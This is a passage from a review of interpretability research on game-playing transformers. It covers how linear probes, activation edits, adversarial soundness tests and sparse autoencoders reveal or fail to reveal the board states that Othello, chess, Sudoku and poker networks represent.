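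In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). The other neurons may depend on longer conditions, on continuous quantities, or on groups of neurons acting together.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether these descriptions matter for the output. When they replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. But accuracy fell sharply when they removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activation, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers.

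A finer test used two patterns for each playable square, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern alone makes a move there legal. The researchers switched off the neurons that the trees matched to one pattern. They then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other held.

| Effect of switching off the neurons for one pattern | That pattern makes the move legal | The other pattern makes it legal |
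|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The tenfold difference in the bottom row is good evidence that the trees pick out the right neurons. But even in that row, the move nearly disappeared in only 7.7 percent of cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal, as Singh and colleagues say.

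These tests also concern the rule for legal moves, which the network applies after it has largely computed the board state. They reveal less about the rule for updating the board. Singh and colleagues describe the first five layers, which compute the board state, as more distributed.

Zhiyuan Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), studies the update more directly, in a six-layer network trained on a 6×6 board. Since single neurons can respond to several unrelated things, Zhang replaced each feed-forward network with a much wider one in which few of the 8,192 units are active at a time. This hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. Zhang then tried to describe each unit with a decision tree that could use about 700 facts about the game.

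In the first layer, decision trees described 58.1 percent of the units almost perfectly. A typical unit there is active as long as neither of two particular squares appears in the list of moves. The share fell to 4.1 percent in the fifth layer and 1.8 percent in the last. Most of the unexplained units in the fifth layer seem to compute which discs flip and in which directions, which is the core of the update rule. More powerful classifiers did little better with the same facts, so Zhang suspects that the list of facts lacks the concepts needed to describe these units.

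The shares in late layers are low partly because the cut-off is strict. With a looser cut-off, trees described 71 percent of the last layer's units, but they often had so many branches that a person could hardly follow them.

### Legal moves before the full board

If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board would never appear in a later layer than the correct moves. To check this, for each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer and found the first one that gave the right set of legal moves.

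From about move 30, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover a fully correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. In some late positions, the probes couldn't recover a fully correct board from any layer. The trend remained when the researchers required only 90 percent of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move legal.

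A shortcut could explain this. Late in the game, few squares are empty, and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The network may be able to predict most legal moves from the empty squares, which it represents from the first layer onward, and a few simple facts such as whether a square is on the border.

Yet edits to the board work about as well at this stage as in general. A shortcut based only on empty squares would not respond when a disc changes owner, so in most of these positions the final output must still depend on who owns the discs.

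Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that several circuits run together, some using the full board and some not. Alternatively, simple circuits may produce a first estimate that later layers refine using the board. The shortcut probably doesn't rely on a spare copy of the board, at least not a linear one. When Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the sixth layer's output and trained a new probe, the new probe did no better than chance.

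This makes late probe errors hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network had failed to compute the board or did not need a perfect board because another circuit already gave the right moves.

### Whether many rules amount to one

A network could follow a single procedure and still have separate rules for separate squares, because a network with a fixed number of layers has no loop that could run one check on every square in turn. Even an engineer who built the official rules into such a network would have to install copies of the same check for different squares. Better signs of a single procedure would be that the copies share a form and that each is exact.

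The evidence is mixed. The A4 rule is inexact, and Lin and co-authors found that it doesn't generalize to other places. But Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes a family of rules that each check whether a given number of discs labelled "mine" lie in a given direction before a given square labelled "yours". These rules are the official condition for a capture, written out case by case. Singh and colleagues regard Maar's flip circuits as global mechanisms that their own method doesn't cover. The network may well combine exact checks of this kind with rough guesses like the A4 rule.

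Rough rules can together produce an accurate board. If three rules are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time, and more rules would raise this further. The network does something similar, but it adds up weighted contributions instead of counting votes. Cao and colleagues found that the resulting board closely follows the rules of Othello. They compared 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc with other legal moves in the same positions that did not flip it. The probe's reading of the disc differed between the two by 14 units of log-odds on average, enough to turn near certainty about one owner into near certainty about the other. All these moves came from roughly the first 35 moves of a game.

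Voting among rules doesn't correct an error they all share. If every rule that applies to a disc checks only whether the squares in a line are occupied, they will all be wrong when the discs in that line have an unusual pattern of owners. A single rule can also make the network's predictions worse in a particular position. In one example from Zhang's thesis, switching off one unit in the second layer raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1 to 91.4 percent.

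Even a low error rate adds up over a game. When Cao and colleagues let the network play 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 contained only legal moves. That is about one illegal move in every 500, where a rules engine would have made none. (The 7.1 percent that they plot for move 58 is also a running total over the game, not the risk on that one move.) Nobody has yet traced these errors to gaps in particular rules, although Lin and co-authors proposed looking for such a link.

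Reading the board correctly therefore doesn't establish which update rule the network applies. One variant that Chawla and colleagues built follows Othello's rules, except that when a move encloses three or more discs in a line, it flips only the outermost two. In a network trained on both games, the probe directions for the two boards were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. An analyst could read the board correctly after every move and still be unable to tell which rule the network was applying until a move enclosed three or more discs in a line.

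## Do chess networks play by the board that a probe reads?

Othello-GPT's board was easiest to read in the version trained on random games, which left open whether a network can learn as much from human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the version trained on championship games had too few to learn from. Far more human games are available for chess, so Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million of them from the website Lichess.

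The networks received each game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character, so they had to learn how people write moves as well as how pieces move. The 8-layer network wrote legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8 percent. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

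Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square. The networks, like Othello-GPT, represent pieces as "mine" or "yours", so he used one set of probes for white's turns and another for black's. The best probes were right on 99.6 percent of squares in the 16-layer network and 99.1 percent in the 8-layer one. Probes on copies of the networks with random weights reached about 75 percent.

The random copies probably score high because many chess squares are empty or still hold their starting piece, which makes them easy to guess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) left those squares out in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The F1 score of their chess probe, which penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

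### Deleting a piece

To find out whether the networks use this board, Karvonen removed pieces from it by vector addition, the method that had worked in Othello-GPT:

1. Take a position and find the piece that the network is about to move, for example a white pawn on c2.
2. Take the direction that the c2 probe uses for "my pawn" and subtract a multiple of it from the activations at several layers. Leave the text of the game unchanged.
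3. Sample five moves from the network and check whether they would be legal if the pawn were gone.

The test covered 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Moves legal on the original board | Moves legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

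Without the edit, most of the illegal moves in the last column are attempts to move the missing piece. An edit that only discouraged the network from moving anything off c2 would therefore also raise the score, because most moves by other pieces are legal on both boards.

The edit also makes the network treat the vacated square as empty in some of its moves. After the deletion, 14.6 percent of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0 percent were illegal on the altered one. At least 6.6 percent of its moves must therefore have been illegal with the piece present and legal without it. Such moves go to or through the vacated square, as when a queen on d3 moves to c2 after the piece on c2 is deleted.

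The edit is far from exact. The 16-layer network made an illegal move once in a thousand tries on the real board and about once in twelve on the edited board. Karvonen could raise the legal share to about 98 percent by trying many edit strengths for each position, but that search requires already knowing which moves are legal. In the example with the c2 pawn, the probe no longer detected that pawn, but its readings of the other pawns also became less distinct, whereas a designed simulator would have left those pawns unchanged.

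Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, got similar results on a larger scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games and made almost 500,000 deletions. The deletions raised the probability the network gave to legal continuations on the altered board from 41.0 to 88.8 percent. Random vectors of the same length left its top prediction unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, so the edit's direction matters, not just its size.

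The researchers also tried moving two pieces at once. After white's e4 and black's d5, the network put 75.8 percent of its probability on capturing with the e4 pawn. They then edited the activations so that black seemed to have answered e5 instead, which blocks the e4 pawn. The probability of moving that pawn became negligible, but the network now gave 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn, whereas people in this very common position usually bring out the knight to f3. The edited activations were good enough to produce a legal move but probably differed from those a real game would have produced.

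### A variable that a chessboard doesn't contain

A rules engine stores nothing about the players' skill. A network that predicts human moves can use information about skill, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

Karvonen looked for a representation of player skill using Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A linear probe on the 16-layer network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on a random copy. To get a direction for skill, Karvonen subtracted the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong players. The network then played 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Draws count as half a win.

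| 16-layer network | No edit | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the direction helped little from the normal starting position, but after 20 random moves it multiplied the win rate by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts how a game will continue, and a game that opens with random moves looks like one between weak players. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill. The network could play better than it did in these games, but its training had led it to predict weak moves after weak play.

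The board therefore doesn't determine the network's move by itself, so an analyst could read all 64 squares correctly and still fail to predict a large change in play. The network's information about the board and about skill is also not fully separate. Karvonen had to keep the skill edits small because large ones made the network produce illegal moves and random characters. In a rules engine, by contrast, the legal moves don't depend on the player's skill.

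### Testing for soundness

The deletion tests used positions from fairly ordinary games, but a chess simulator has to be right about every legal position. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, turn this requirement into a definition. Let s be a list of legal moves, W(s) the set of continuations that the rules allow after it, and m(s) the continuation that the network chooses. The network is sound if

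m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s with W(s) ≠ ∅

A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after any legal game that can still continue. Completeness is the separate requirement that it consider every legal move. Theorists have proved that no learner can be sure of achieving both from examples alone, even for fairly simple formal languages, though soundness alone is possible in principle.

By definition, soundness must hold for every valid list of moves, so a single counterexample disproves it, however well a network does on average. Balogh and Jelasity searched for such counterexamples. They trained 24 networks with 12 layers each, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other chess engines,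 and 16 million human games from Lichess.

The four objectives were:

- **Next token.** The network predicts the move that was actually played, first the starting square and then the destination.
- **Distribution.** The network learns to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece and then to every square that the chosen piece can reach. This teaches the rules more directly, because in expert games a terrible move is as rare as an illegal one.
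- **Next token with a joint probe.** The researchers attach a linear board probe to the last layer and train it together with the network, so that training also pushes the network to make the board readable.
- **Distribution with a joint probe.** This combines the second objective with the same probe.

The strongest attack is a program that plays white against the network. On each turn, it tries every legal move and plays the one after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The program plays only legal moves, so every game it presents to the network is valid. It wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. Balogh and Jelasity tested each network on 1,000 ten-move openings from its own training data.

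### High averages, frequent failures

In ordinary tests on new games, the networks trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time, but none of the 24 networks was sound.

The next-token network trained on 10 million random games shows how far apart the two measures can be. It chose legal moves 99.86 percent of the time. If it made 50 moves in a game and its errors were independent, it would fail in about 7 percent of games. Under the strongest attack it failed in 97.2 percent. Its errors are rare in ordinary play, but they are easy to find for a program that looks one move ahead. (About half of these failures were false predictions that the game had ended. Illegal moves alone accounted for failures in 44.5 percent of games.)

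Many of the networks trained on the distribution objective did well until a game passed 150 moves, the longest length in the training data, and then suddenly became unreliable. The Lichess version failed in 91.4 percent of games even when white moved at random, but those games lasted about 132 moves on average after the opening. How a bishop moves doesn't depend on the game's length, so a network that computed its moves only from the board would not fail this way.

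The general result also held when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests with 24 networks of a different architecture, LLaMA, which were even less sound, and with networks that sampled from the most probable moves instead of always taking the top one.

The next-token network trained on Lichess games seemed to be an exception. The strongest attack beat it in only 38 to 39 percent of games that began from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that learning to predict sensible moves had made the network good at keeping games in familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves.

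| Opening | Failures when white moves at random | Failures under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | 38–39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

After 30 random moves by each side, the network failed in half of its games even against an opponent that wasn't trying to cause errors. Imitation of weak players can't easily explain this, since even the weak players in the training data made only legal moves.

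The random openings were longer as well as less familiar, so the table alone doesn't separate the effects of length and unfamiliarity. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, controlled for length. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game after every move, and tested them on human games and on random games cut to the same lengths. Performance on human games improved little beyond about 18 million parameters, but architectures still performed differently on random games at about 43 million, the largest size tested. Unfamiliar play is therefore a harder test even at equal length.

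Chess networks handle unfamiliar positions better when they are given the board than when they must work it out from moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a transformer a written description of the board instead of a list of moves. It chose legal moves every time in familiar positions, 96 to 99.6 percent of the time in most kinds of unfamiliar position (such as boards with three white queens or a shuffled back row), and 90.2 percent of the time on boards with up to 15 white knights. This suggests that tracking the board is part of the difficulty for networks that receive only moves. But Mészáros and colleagues averaged over positions and did not search for the worst ones, so their network may well be unsound too.

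### Evidence that the probed board doesn't drive the moves

A network can make an illegal move because its internal board is wrong, because it applies the rules wrongly, or because it doesn't choose its moves from that board at all. Balogh and Jelasity found several signs that the board they could read had little to do with the network's choices. All of these signs concern linear probes on the last layer.

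In the most direct test, a program attacked the probe by playing the legal white move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, the attack should cause many illegal replies. The attack misled the probe but caused fewer failures than random play. The next-token network trained on 10 million random games failed in 54.1 percent of games under the attack, compared with 67.3 percent against random white moves. For the Lichess network after 60 random moves, the figures were 24.5 and 49.5 percent.

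Training with a joint probe hardly made the network sounder either. In the same random-game network, it raised the share of squares the probe read correctly from 95.5 percent to almost 100 percent. But the share of legal moves stayed at 99.85 percent, and the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6 percent of games.

Balogh and Jelasity then compared the gradients of two output heads that both take the network's last-layer activations as input. One head predicts the next token and the other is the board probe. Each head's gradient is the direction in which a small change to those activations would increase its error fastest. If the heads relied on the same features, their gradients should tend to line up. Across the 24 networks, the average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The two heads seem to use separate parts of the last layer.

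Finally, they checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the attack on the probe were legal on the board that the probe read, as they would be if the network were following a mistaken board. In the networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19 percent of the illegal moves were legal on the probed board. (These figures follow the table's caption. The running text reverses the ratio, which would contradict the argument it supports.) In networks trained on only 500,000 games, the figure was 26 to 58 percent, so a mistaken board may explain more of their errors.

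This last result could also occur if a network has the right board and uses it, but applies a faulty rule. The most common errors included attempts to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because it was blocked or couldn't resolve a check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and illegal castling. Only a move from an empty square, or a move of the opponent's piece, clearly points to a wrong board. Balogh and Jelasity note that the other errors could come from a wrong board, faulty rules or both.

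### Why the two studies may disagree

When Karvonen changed the board that the probe reads, the network's moves changed too, but Balogh and Jelasity found almost no relation between the probed board and the moves. The results likely differ because the studies examined different layers, though neither study tested this explanation.

Karvonen's most accurate probes were in the sixth of 8 layers and the twelfth of 16. Balogh and Jelasity used the last layer of 12. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network one layer at a time, which shows how much the choice of layer matters:

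| Edited layer | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

The figure was 41.0 percent without any edit. An analyst who edited only the last layer would have concluded that the network's board had almost no effect on its moves.

In a preprint of their article, Davis and colleagues report the same pattern in their 12-layer network. Edits worked best between the third and seventh layers and less well after that, although probes on the last layer were still right on 94 percent of squares, close to the peak of 95 percent. Davis and colleagues think late edits fail because the network has already used the board by then. In Othello networks, too, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes could still read the board there.

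If this is right, the nearly perpendicular gradients are unsurprising. By the last layer, the network has turned the board into scores for the possible moves, and what remains of the board may be a leftover copy. A joint probe could then train the network to carry a cleaner copy to the last layer without improving the computation that picks the move. The weak attack on the probe is harder to explain this way, because positions that spoil the copy in the last layer should often spoil the board in earlier layers too, unless the copy degrades by itself.

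The labels differ too. Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes to identify the colour of each piece and used the same probe for both players' turns. A linear probe did badly at this task in Othello-GPT, because the network stored pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour. Balogh and Jelasity's chess probes did much better, but on the Lichess network they were right on only 92 percent of the squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as occupied. Karvonen avoided the problem by using separate probes for white's and black's turns. The colour probes may therefore have found a different version of the board from the one the network uses to choose its moves.

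The finding that the networks are unsound still holds, because it depends on their moves, not on any probe. Karvonen's experiment does not show that a network is sound, since an edit can work in thousands of ordinary positions and fail in strange ones. A network may well choose its moves from an internal board in familiar games but make mistakes in unfamiliar ones, where either the board or the rules it applies may be faulty.

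Balogh and Jelasity have published their networks, so other researchers could test the explanation. They would train probes at every layer, separately for white's and black's turns, and repeat the deletion test one layer at a time. If deletions change the moves in the middle layers but not in the last, the two studies agree. If deletions don't change the moves at any layer, these networks probably don't choose their moves from any board that a linear probe can read, and Karvonen's result doesn't apply to them.

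The same probes could help find the cause of the illegal moves. The researchers would stop the game just before an illegal reply and read the board from the middle layers. If that board was wrong, they could write in the correct one and see whether the reply became legal. If it was already right, the network either applied a faulty rule to it or chose the move without using it.

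## How can an analyst know which description of the world a network uses?

The Othello and chess probes are all trained to predict what is on a given square, because people record a board square by square. But a network may track something else, and a probe can find only what its maker labeled. The mismatch was small in Othello, where linear probes did badly with the labels "black or white" but very well with "mine or yours". In Sudoku, the labels that work are further from what a person would try first.

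### Rows, columns and boxes

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes. Some cells hold digits from the start. The solver fills the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is not already in that cell's row, column or box.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each puzzle was a list of placements, such as "row 1, column 1 is 5". The clues came first, then a marker, then the steps of a conventional solving program, including its wrong guesses. The network correctly completed 97.5 percent of 150,000 new grids.

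At the marker, the network has received all the clues but has not yet placed a digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes on the activations there:

| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | About 80% correct |
| If this cell is empty, is this digit a candidate for it? | 729 | Perfect in layers 4 to 6 |
| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | Perfect in the middle layers |

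An analyst who had trained only the first set would probably have concluded that the network has a blurred picture of the board.

The candidate probes gave a clue to the third question. For any one digit, the probe directions of two cells were nearly perpendicular if the cells had no row, column or box in common. Their cosine similarity was about 0.33 if they shared one of these and about 0.65 if they shared two. These values are close to what we would get if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. The cosine similarity would then be 1/3 for cells that share one of the three and 2/3 for cells that share two.

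Researchers had some reason to try candidates, because solving programs keep lists of them. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) had compared an earlier Sudoku transformer with such a program. The network's outputs for empty cells largely matched the program's candidate lists, even though those lists were not in its training data.

### Why candidates are linear and full cells are not

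Take one cell and one digit. Let R be 1 if the digit occurs in the cell's row and 0 if it doesn't, and define C and B in the same way for the column and the box. The digit is a candidate exactly when all three are 0. The score

½ − (R + C + B)

is therefore positive for candidates and negative for all other digits. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it from the row, column and box directions.

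The same facts don't determine which digit a full cell holds. If row 1, column 1 holds a 5, then R, C and B are all 1 for that digit. But they are also all 1 if the cell is empty and its row, column and box each contain a 5.

Even all 243 facts together do not always determine the board. For example, one board might have 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, while an otherwise identical board has them in row 2, column 1 and row 1, column 4. Both boards have a 5 in rows 1 and 2, in columns 1 and 4, and in the first two boxes, so no probe could tell them apart from these facts alone. Both also rule out further 5s in the same cells, so a network can place the next 5 without using the difference.

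This may also explain why the cell probes reached 80 percent. The digit in a filled cell always occurs in that cell's row, column and box. When a puzzle has only a few clues, not many other digits occur in all three, so a probe can often predict the right one.

### Does the network use these facts?

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 300 positions in which the network was about to place a certain digit in a certain cell. They took the activations from before and after that placement. Along three probe directions, those for the digit in the cell's row, column and box, they replaced the earlier value with the later one:

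x′ = x + Σ (w · x_after − w · x) w

Here x is the activation vector before the placement, and the sum runs over the three unit-length directions w. The edited activations represent the row, column and box as already containing the digit, so the network should no longer place it there.

The network's top prediction changed in 99 percent of cases. The original placement's score, which had averaged 16.8 before conversion to a probability, fell by about 25 points when the edit was in layer 4. The new top prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 76 percent of cases for edits in layer 3, 73 percent in layer 4, and about 60 percent in layers 6 and 7.

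The edit only adds restrictions, so any placement that is valid on the edited board is also valid on the original. So in about a quarter of cases, the new prediction was not a valid placement on either board. Some of these predictions may have been markers, such as the one that opens a guess. The two percentages also don't distinguish the middle layers from the lowest layer, where the row, column and box code has not yet formed. Edits there changed the top prediction in 98.7 percent of cases, and 72.3 percent of the new predictions were valid. Only the fall in the score was clearly smaller there, at 14 points. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that this part of their evidence relies on a single editing method.

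The network's components provide better evidence. Some attention heads in the middle layers read mainly from one box, or from three neighbouring rows or columns. When the researchers replaced such a head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in the region it reads from rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while those in a comparable region fell slightly.

In the last layer, 91 neurons each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Kniazev and Fijalkow took boards with two such cells and switched off the neurons for one of them. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 59 percentage points, and the score for the other cell rose slightly. The network therefore represents the board by rows, columns and boxes in the middle layers and by individual cells in the last. An analyst would need both descriptions to follow a decision from clues to placement.

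### One network, several sets of rules

The networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two Othello-like games at once apparently use one shared code for the board in both games. Probe directions from one game could edit the other game's board even when the two sets of directions were not very similar. For DelFlank, the variant in which enclosed discs disappear, the cosine similarity with ordinary Othello's directions was only about 0.67. Networks trained on varied data may still need more than one description for the same kind of input.

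Another variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but shuffles the names of the squares, so the token for C4 in one game may mean G7 in the other. In a network trained on both games, the probe directions for the same square and state in the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than for unrelated directions.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation that best aligns one game's directions with the other's. A rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so two sets of directions can match perfectly only if they have the same shape. After rotation, the similarity was 0.98. Rotations in 512 dimensions are flexible enough to bring even random directions to a similarity of 0.68, so that is the right baseline.

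The rotation also carries over to the network's predictions. The researchers estimated a single rotation from the activations of paired games, pooled over all layers. When they gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations at any one layer except the last, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, on a scale where 1 is the best possible prediction and 0 is uniform guessing. An analyst with only the ordinary Othello probes would have found no board in the scrambled games, although the network represents it equally well there.

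Some lists of moves are legal in two games but lead to different boards. In NoMidFlip, the variant that flips only the ends of an enclosed line, the middle disc of three keeps its owner, so the board differs from ordinary Othello's, but play can often continue legally in both games. The best prediction is then a weighted average:

P(move) = P(game 1) × P(move in game 1) + P(game 2) × P(move in game 2)

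If both games are equally likely and a move is one of ten legal moves in the first game but illegal in the second, its probability should be 5 percent. To predict such probabilities correctly, the network needs information about where the two boards differ.

The network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip represents both boards, though as the game goes on it becomes less accurate on squares where they differ. Its directions for the two games are most alike on squares where the boards usually agree and least alike where they often conflict. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 adjusts the balance between the two games. Chawla and colleagues found that, among moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's moves received 48 percent of the probability. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised this share to 68 percent, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 percent.

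The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaves differently, probably because move lists that fit both games are so rare. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal Othello games at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On lists that fit both, the Othello probes in layer 5 were right on about 99 percent of squares and the DelFlank probes on about 67 percent, so the network had largely stopped representing the DelFlank board. Adding a "DelFlank" direction in layer 2 partly restored that board, raising the DelFlank probes' accuracy to 77 percent. A probe that works on typical games can therefore fail on particular inputs because the network is processing them as a different game.

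### Searching without labels

In all these studies, people wrote the labels. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the features first and name them afterwards. It is a separate small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. The decoder rebuilds x from the strengths:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the activation space, and b is a fixed offset. Training makes the copy as close to x as possible while keeping most strengths at zero for any one input. The analyst then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and tries to work out what the feature stands for.

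Board games suit this search because the true state of the board is known, so features can be checked against it. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders each for chess and Othello, with up to 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers, and used two scores. Coverage measures how well single features match single facts, such as "my knight is on f3", by averaging the F1 score of the best feature for each fact. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the features together. It labels each feature with the facts it indicates with at least 95 percent precision, then combines the labels of all active features.

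| Best score | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Although the features were trained without labels, together they recovered most of the board, but single features often failed to match single squares. The coverage scores for Othello may be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code divides by 192 facts but counts only 128 of them because it leaves out empty squares. No autoencoder can therefore score above 0.667. The linear probes' score of 0.99 must have been calculated differently.

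Newer autoencoders have not closed the gap. Cao and colleagues (2026) compared eight types on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with roughly the same number of active features. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so what an analyst finds depends heavily on the type used.

A poor result is hard to recognise when the true directions are unknown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the best found 43 percent.

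Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for edits. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

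The features also depend on choices the analyst makes before training. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, stretched some coordinates of their artificial data up to 100 times as much as others, which loses no information. Autoencoders trained in the coordinates that generated the data found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the true ones. With the wrong scaling, the average fell to about 0.5.

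The analyst also chooses the number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that the features of a large autoencoder are often combinations of features from a smaller one. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

In practice, researchers still use labels to check the features an autoencoder finds. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies autoencoders to Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of different strengths, and compares the resulting features with 93 labelled chess concepts. This comparison is needed because reproducing the network's activations accurately would not show that the features capture anything about chess.

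### When the true state is hidden

In poker, a player can't see the opponents' cards, so a network given only that player's information can't work out the full state. The best it can do is give each possible state s a probability b(s), known as a belief. The probability of any later event is then the sum of b(s) × v(s) over all states, where v(s) is the probability of the event in state s. A probe's labels should therefore be probabilities, since a probe for the actual hidden cards would fail even on a perfect network.

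A small experiment shows that transformers can represent beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal, and a linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced it closely.

The evidence from poker is weaker. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. Linear probes identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80 percent accuracy, and nonlinear probes with about 98 percent. With the other players' cards hidden, a nonlinear probe's estimate of the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the chance found by simulation, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Both signals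 were strongest in the earliest layers, where the cards are easiest to read, so the nonlinear probes may have calculated part of these values from the cards. Kamel and colleagues did not test whether editing the values changes the network's play.

*IRumAI* (2026), a study of Indian rummy, used a better baseline. It trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's hand from a playing network's activations and compared the probe with card counting, which treats all unseen cards as equally likely. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand than card counting did. The extra information probably comes from the cards the opponent picked up and discarded.

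### What a probe's failure and success can show

A probe with the right labels and the right direction can still fail. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their 243 Sudoku probes, without retraining, to later steps of the same puzzles. As the grid filled up, the share of fully correct readings fell towards zero. Yet each middle-layer probe still gave higher scores when the digit was present than when it was absent. Only the cut-off between the two was wrong, because the probes had learned it from grids with few digits. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the state.

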